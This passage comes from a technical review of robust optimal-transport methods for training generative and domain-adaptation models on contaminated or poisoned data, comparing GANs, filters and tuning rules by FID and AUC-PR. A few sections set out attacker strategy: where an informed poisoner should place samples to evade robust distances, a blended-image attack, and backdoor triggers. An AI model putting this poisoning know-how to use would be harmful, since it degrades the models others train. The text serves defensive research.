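Mehra and colleagues also describe an attack that might evade such a classifier. They blend a faint target image into a source image of the same class and give the result a false label, so the poisoned image looks like source data. When the target image made up 10% of the blend, DANN's accuracy when adapting from MNIST to USPS stayed at 92%, but the accuracy of MCD, which aligns the domains by comparing two classifiers, fell from 90% to 7%.

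### What an informed poisoner would do

An attacker who controls a share ε of the data and knows the fitting method can shift an ordinary W_2 fit the most by placing the poisoned samples as far away as possible. Very distant samples do not help the attacker if the fit uses a robust distance.

With a capped W_1, samples above the ceiling have no pull, so the poison should lie just below it. With squared distance and a KL penalty, a sample at distance L from its match has a weight of about e^(−L²/τ) and a pull proportional to L. The attacker therefore maximises

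L · e^(−L²/τ)

which is largest at L = √(τ/2). At τ = 0.4, the value that Jacobs and colleagues chose for their normal model, the best distance is 0.45. Poison at distance 2 would have only about one three-thousandth of that pull. Against partial transport, the attacker should hide the poison among the tails of the clean data, where leaving it out saves no more than leaving out genuine samples.

Robust distances still limit the damage this kind of attacker can do. In the running example, the W_2 fit shifts without bound as the poison moves farther away, but 10% contamination can make N(0, 1) indistinguishable from a shifted copy of itself only if the shift is at most 0.28.

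Many real attackers do not care about the overall fit. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, such as a coloured square, to the poisoned images so that the trained model misbehaves whenever the mark appears. A small mark hardly changes the distance between images, so transport cost is a poor basis for rejecting the poisoned ones. Filters based on distance have a similar weakness. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) concludes that anomaly detectors are suited to outliers that arise independently, but not to poisoned points that an attacker has coordinated.

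There appears to be no published test of robust transport against targeted poisoning. The closest work is *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), which defends CLIP, a model that links images with text. The defense uses transport for fine-grained matching but keeps the marginal constraints, so it does not test the effect of relaxing them.

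### Genuine samples that are expensive to move

A rare category can look like contamination, because both are small groups that lie apart from the rest of the data. *RPP* (2026) reports that existing defences against backdoor attacks become much less accurate as a dataset's class sizes become more unequal. Many of these defences look for unusual clusters or compare statistics across classes. *RPP* instead proposes examining how the model's response to each sample changes when noise is added.

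Robust GANs are likely to have the same difficulty. If they give outliers less weight because the generator does not yet produce them, they may also give less weight to images from a genuine category that the generator is slow to learn. Training would then do less to teach the generator that category.

Balaji and colleagues trained their robust GAN on clean images to check for this. The table gives the FIDs.

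| Dataset and network | Ordinary GAN | Robust GAN, ρ = 0 | Robust GAN, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DCGAN | 28.46 | 29.11 | 29.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 21.73 | 21.98 | 21.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 15.60 | 15.61 | 15.32 |

They conclude that the robust GAN did not drop any part of the distribution. At ρ = 0 all the weights must be equal, so the first two columns describe essentially the same method, and the gap of 0.65 between them in the top row roughly shows how much results vary between training runs. Raising ρ to 0.3 has a smaller effect than that. Since a radius of 0.3 allows the weights to remove up to 37.5% of the data, the result is good evidence against large losses.

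Mukherjee and colleagues also report no degradation on clean data, but they tested this by estimating the mean of a Gaussian. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, a method could discard both tails and still find the right mean, so the test cannot show whether the method loses rare samples.

In domain adaptation, Balaji and colleagues intend the weights to favour easy samples. Photographs that resemble the computer-rendered images get high weights, and those that are hard to adapt get low ones. Without any added outliers, this weighting raised average accuracy from 59.5% to 63.9% with a ResNet-18 network and from 69.3% to 72.7% with a ResNet-101. These averages do not show whether accuracy fell on unusual photographs.

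### Whether FID would detect a missing group

FID is not sensitive enough to rule out the loss of a small group. Suppose a generator reproduces everything except one group, which makes up a share π of the data. Let D be the distance between the group's average features and those of the rest, and let s be the standard deviation of the features in that direction. If the group and the rest have the same covariance, and the gap lies along one of its principal axes, the FID is

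π²D² + ( √(s² + π(1 − π)D²) − s )²

The first term comes from the means and the second from the covariances. When π is small, both grow with its square. With D = 3s, omitting a group that makes up 10% of the data gives 0.21·s², while omitting one that makes up 1% gives 0.0028·s², about 75 times less. If losing a CIFAR-10 class added 10 points to the FID, losing a group a tenth as large would add about 0.13, well below the variation between runs in the table above. With an imperfect generator, the omission could offset another error and lower the score.

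The experiments on clean data don't show whether robust transport drops rare but valid samples. CIFAR-10 has no rare class, and each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 makes up 1% of the images, so a generator could miss one without a noticeable change in FID. A direct test would be to train a generator on a dataset with a known rare group and count how often it produces samples from that group. No published study seems to have done this for robust transport.

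The nearest thing to a direct count comes from Mukherjee and colleagues' search for unfamiliar digits, where the capped cost wrongly flagged 118 of 8,000 genuine images. The errors were very uneven:

| Genuine digit | Images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 32 |
| 4 | 22 |

If the five digits were about equally common, the method discarded roughly 3% of the 2s and almost none of the 1s. This is probably because people write 1s in much the same way, so each has a close match in the reference set, while 2s vary more. A robust distance can therefore discard samples mainly from the most varied class, even when every class is common.

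## Direct comparisons, tuning and computing time

Few experiments compare robust methods on the same contaminated data, and each was run by the inventors of one of the methods. These experiments often relied on information a practitioner may not have, such as the true share of outliers or a set of clean samples.

### Robust GANs on noisy photographs

Nietert and colleagues trained four Wasserstein GANs on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with 5% uniform noise. They ran two of them, Balaji and colleagues' weight-network GAN and Staerman and colleagues' median-of-means GAN, from published code with default settings. The third was a control, Balaji and colleagues' GAN with its weights switched off. The fourth, the partial-transport GAN, added the extra term to the control's critic loss, with a budget of ε = 0.07. The table gives FIDs against the clean photographs.

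| Training batches (128 images each) | Partial transport | Weight network | Median-of-means | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 38.6 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.2 |
| 60,000 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 49.6 | 39.1 |
| 100,000 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 | 31.4 |

Partial transport is clearly the best method throughout. The weight network ends with an FID only one point better than the control's, too small a difference to be meaningful with one FID per method. Median-of-means ends much worse than the control, but it uses a different network architecture, which Nietert and colleagues think partly explains its poor result. A fair comparison would need a control with the same architecture.

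Robustness may not explain all of partial transport's lead over the control. The control was still improving when training stopped, and the gap had shrunk from 20.6 points to 17.0 and then 12.5. Partial transport was about as good after 20,000 batches as the control was after 60,000. Penalising the critic's highest score might speed up training even without outliers, and a run on clean photographs would have shown whether it does. In Fatras's harder test, partial transport usually failed to beat the ordinary GAN, which is another reason for caution.

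Nietert and colleagues left out the capped cost because the GAN of Mukherjee and colleagues did not appear to scale to images. That algorithm compares every generated sample with the whole dataset. Ma and colleagues derived a critic with a limited range that needs only a batch at a time, and they report that GANs trained with it outperform existing Wasserstein GANs.

### Capped costs and reweighted samples

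Mukherjee and colleagues compared their capped cost with Balaji and colleagues' reweighting on smaller versions of their two main experiments, which involved estimating a mean and finding unfamiliar digits.

| | Capped cost | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimation, 200 samples: average error | 0.196 ± 0.100 | 0.212 ± 0.074 |
| Mean estimation: running time | 35 seconds | 7,745 seconds |
| Unfamiliar digits, 1,000 images: accuracy | 86% | 80% |
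| Unfamiliar digits: running time | 6 seconds | 3,343 seconds |

(The paper labels the accuracies as errors.)

The two methods tied on mean estimation, and both came close to the error of about 0.17 that the 160 clean samples alone would give. On the digits, reweighting did no better than labelling every image clean, which is correct for 800 of the 1,000. It gave few samples a weight of exactly zero, so flagging outliers required an extra threshold, and tuning that threshold did not help much.

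Reweighting took over two hours to estimate a mean from 200 samples, about 220 times as long as the capped cost. However, these runs solved the discrete problem with CVXPY, a general-purpose convex optimisation package, instead of using the weight network. The weight network processed 100,000 batches of photographs in the GAN comparison, so the timings are a poor guide to how long a robust GAN takes to train.

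A standard Sinkhorn implementation of unbalanced transport worked on the 1,000 samples of the main mean-estimation experiment but failed on the full digit experiment, which compares two sets of 10,000 images.

### Filters on benchmark data

Xu and colleagues compared their three Wasserstein filters with a spectral filter and two standard outlier detectors, Deep Isolation Forest and COPOD. Deep Isolation Forest is a neural-network version of Isolation Forest, and COPOD scores samples by how extreme their values are in each coordinate. The table gives averages over 14 tabular datasets and 12 sets of molecules. AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the share of outliers, so AUC-PR is a stricter test than AUC-ROC when outliers are rare.

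| Filter | Tabular AUC-ROC | Tabular AUC-PR | Molecules AUC-ROC | Molecules AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Isolation Forest | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| COPOD | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| SlicedWF | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| SinkWF | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Spectral filter | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| SinkMarg | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Deep Isolation Forest has the best averages on the tabular data, although Xu and colleagues conclude that their filters are consistently superior to the alternatives. SinkWF does best on the molecular datasets, but no filter does well there. Its AUC-PR of 0.10 is only slightly better than the 0.06 or so expected from guessing, since outliers make up about 6% of those datasets on average.

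The Wasserstein filters have a clearer advantage when clean points surround the outliers. In one test, the clean data formed two concentric circles, and the outliers, 15% of the data, formed a small cluster inside the outer circle. SinkWF had an AUC-ROC of 0.99, compared with 0.38 for the spectral filter and 0.05 for Deep Isolation Forest, because the last two flagged the outer circle as outlying. When the outlier cluster was far from the clean data, SinkWF and the spectral filter both scored 1.00.

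The papers' comparisons hardly overlap, so it is hard to say whether their rankings agree. Balaji and colleagues' method did worse than a competing method in two papers, once as a neural network and once as a discrete solver. Partial transport and the capped cost each did well in their inventors' tests but ranked behind Fatras's classifier in his tests. No neutral group seems to have tested all of these methods on the same data.

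### Choosing how much to ignore

Every robust method has a setting for how much it may ignore, and the rules for choosing it have different requirements.

| Setting | Rule | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Radius ρ | compute it from the share of outliers, or compare several values on validation data | a known share, or clean validation data |
| Ceiling 2λ | take the 99th percentile of matched costs between two clean subsamples | a trusted clean dataset |
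| Budget ε | take the smallest share at which some model fits the rest of the data | a rigid model family and unlimited data |
| Penalty τ | find the bend in a curve of fitted distances | well-separated outliers and many fits |
| Share to filter out | find the largest gap between the sorted weights | a sharp division between good and bad samples |

Validation data for choosing ρ must be free of outliers. If they contain the same outliers as the training data, a generator that reproduces the outliers scores better than one that leaves them out.

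Mukherjee and colleagues' rule for λ also depends on clean data. It splits off two subsamples of a trusted dataset, matches them by ordinary transport and sets the ceiling so that about 1% of the matches have a higher transport cost. In their digit experiment, the method wrongly flagged 1.5% of the ordinary digits, close to the 1% the rule implies. But if scattered outliers in the "clean" dataset affect more than 1% of the matches, the ceiling is based on the transport cost of an outlier and is too high to exclude similar ones. The ceiling is also set for a model that already fits well. Early in training, many clean samples may be farther from the model than the ceiling allows, and the algorithm ignores them.

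The exact value of λ often matters little. Mukherjee and colleagues varied it from 0.001 to 1,000 in their mean-estimation task, with 0% to 25% outliers. A wide range of values worked at every level of contamination, and the capped cost was never worse than ordinary transport. The range narrowed as the outliers moved closer to the clean data.

Ma and colleagues instead use their concentration inequalities to choose λ from the data. Outliers loosen these bounds less when the ceiling is low, but a low ceiling also hides real differences, so the choice of λ must account for both effects.

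They criticise Nietert and colleagues for not explaining how to choose the budget ε. The 2024 paper does give a rule, which sets ε to the smallest total variation distance between the data and any model in the family. In the running example, with 10% of the data at 10 and the model N(θ, 1), this gives exactly 0.1. The rule never overestimates ε if the family contains the clean distribution, and the error bound for unlimited data still holds.

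However, this rule does not help in training a GAN. The total variation distance is always 1 when there are finitely many samples and the model is smooth. If the data are unlimited and the generator is flexible enough to copy the outliers, the distance is 0, which would remove the protection against them.

When outliers are farther from the clean data than any two clean points are from each other, the 2022 version suggests looking instead for a bend in the curve of transport cost against budget. As the budget grows, the cost falls quickly while the plan is discarding outliers and more slowly once only clean samples are left. Jacobs and colleagues use the same idea to choose τ. Outliers near the clean data make the bend less clear, because discarding them reduces the cost only slightly more than discarding clean samples does.

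Xu and colleagues' automatic rule adjusts the assumed share of contamination during filtering. SinkWF starts with a guess such as 10%, sorts the samples by weight after each step, and treats everything below the largest gap in the weights as contamination. With this rule, the average AUC-PR stays at 0.10 on the molecules but falls from 0.42 to 0.28 on the tabular data, and on one dataset with 7% outliers it falls from 0.96 to 0.26. Xu and colleagues describe the loss of performance as negligible, which is true only for the molecules. The rule also always discards some samples, because even clean data has a largest gap.

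Besides the share, SinkWF needs other settings, which Xu and colleagues chose by a grid search over 36 combinations. Scoring those combinations by how well they detect outliers requires labelled examples. Xu and colleagues also offer a version with one fewer setting, which enforces the limit on each weight by projection instead of a penalty. Its average AUC-ROC on the tabular data is 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the penalty version.

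### Guessing too low or too high

Guessing too low is usually worse when the outliers are far away. Suppose a filter in the running example removes outliers first and then, if its quota is not full, the highest clean samples. The table gives the W_1 distance between the filtered data and the clean distribution.

| Share removed | What is wrong with the remaining data | Outliers at 10 | Outliers at 100 |
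|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% are outliers | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| 10% | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 5.6% of the clean data are missing | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The error from removing too little grows with the distance of the outliers, while the error from removing too much depends only on the clean data. It therefore makes sense to set the removal budget somewhat above the contamination level. Nietert and colleagues used a budget of 7% for 5% contamination and 25% for 20%.

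Xu and colleagues tested the effect of unnecessary filtering by removing 5% of an uncontaminated set of digits before training a diffusion model. Across eight runs with different filters, the FID ranged from 8.9 to 16.2 and averaged 12.7, compared with 12.5 in a single run without filtering. Average image quality did not suffer, but removing 5% of the data can eliminate a whole category of that size, and FID may not reflect the loss.

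### Extra networks and large tables

Among the robust generators, Balaji and colleagues' method has to train a third network, while partial transport and UOTM do not.

Methods that compute a transport plan for the whole dataset usually need the distance between every pair of points. For the 70,000 digits that Xu and colleagues filtered, a full table of these distances would have 4.9 billion entries and take up about 20 gigabytes in single precision. They ran SinkWF on this dataset with a memory-efficient library.

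SlicedWF avoids the table, and its memory use grows only linearly with the number of samples. But with 3,000 random lines, 100 optimisation steps and ten restarts, it has to sort 70,000 projected points about three million times. A filter runs only once for each dataset, though, and any number of models can then use the result.

The GAN algorithm of Mukherjee and colleagues doesn't need a full table either, but it computes the distance from each generated sample to every data point. On CIFAR-10, it compares each generated image with 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, or about 150 million numbers in total.

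### Outliers in a minibatch

Neural networks train on small random batches, so the share of outliers varies from step to step. With 5% contamination, a batch of 128 images contains 6.4 outliers on average, and about 96% of batches contain between 2 and 11. Nearly one batch in five contains at least nine, which exceeds the 7% budget in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

This variation affects the methods differently. Balaji and colleagues normalise the weights within each batch. The correct radius for 5% contamination is ρ = 0.026, but removing 11 outliers from a batch of 128 would require ρ = 0.047, so the weight network either leaves some weight on the outliers or incurs a penalty.

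The partial-transport GAN is less affected by this problem because its critic carries over from one batch to the next, so sampling errors in the batch averages cancel out over many steps. Errors in the maximum do not cancel in the same way, because the highest score in a batch is usually below the highest score in the dataset. With 1% contamination, just over half of all batches of 64 contain no outliers, and at those steps the penalty lowers a clean image's score instead of an outlier's.

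A separate plan for each batch causes a larger error. Suppose the data have ten equally common classes and the generator is perfect. In two random batches of 64, one real and one generated, the class counts differ enough that about a fifth of the images have no partner of the same class. Ordinary transport has to match these images across classes. Partial transport with a budget of 5% can leave out only a quarter of them, and may use up the whole budget on clean images. Larger batches reduce the mismatch, but quadrupling the batch size only halves it.

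### From GANs to diffusion and flow models

The robust GANs are protected partly because an untrained generator does not usually produce the outliers. Diffusion and flow models lack this protection because their training loss includes outliers from the first step. That loss also contains no transport distance to relax, so the GAN comparisons provide little evidence about how to protect these models.

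The FID results are also hard to generalize to other models. The best GAN in Nietert and colleagues' comparison reached an FID of 18.9, while Heilmann and Ochs's flow models reached about 3.5 on clean CIFAR-10. An extra term that improves a weak generator by 12 points may be correcting faults that a stronger generator does not have.

Filtering transfers most directly because it does not depend on the model. The table lists Xu and colleagues' diffusion results for digits with a random quarter masked, and adds the projection versions of their filters.

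| Filter | AUC-PR, 5% masked | FID, 5% masked | AUC-PR, 15% masked | FID, 15% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.2 | – | 21.1 |
| SlicedWF, penalty | 1.00 | 20.8 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| SlicedWF, projection | 0.97 | 7.2 | 0.88 | 7.6 |
| SinkWF, penalty | 0.71 | 16.2 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| SinkWF, projection | 0.57 | 23.0 | 0.33 | 23.5 |

At 15% contamination, the results follow the expected order. Near-perfect filtering gives the best FID, slightly worse filtering gives a slightly worse FID, and poor filtering is no better than none. At 5% there is no such order, so the order at 15% may be partly due to chance.

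For flow models, the most reliable evidence is Heilmann and Ochs's comparison of squared and unsquared losses, which did not include a filter or a relaxed transport distance. No published experiment appears to compare the generators that a filter, a robust loss and a robust transport method each produce from the same contaminated images. Such a test would need several training runs per method and a count of the outliers that each model still generates.
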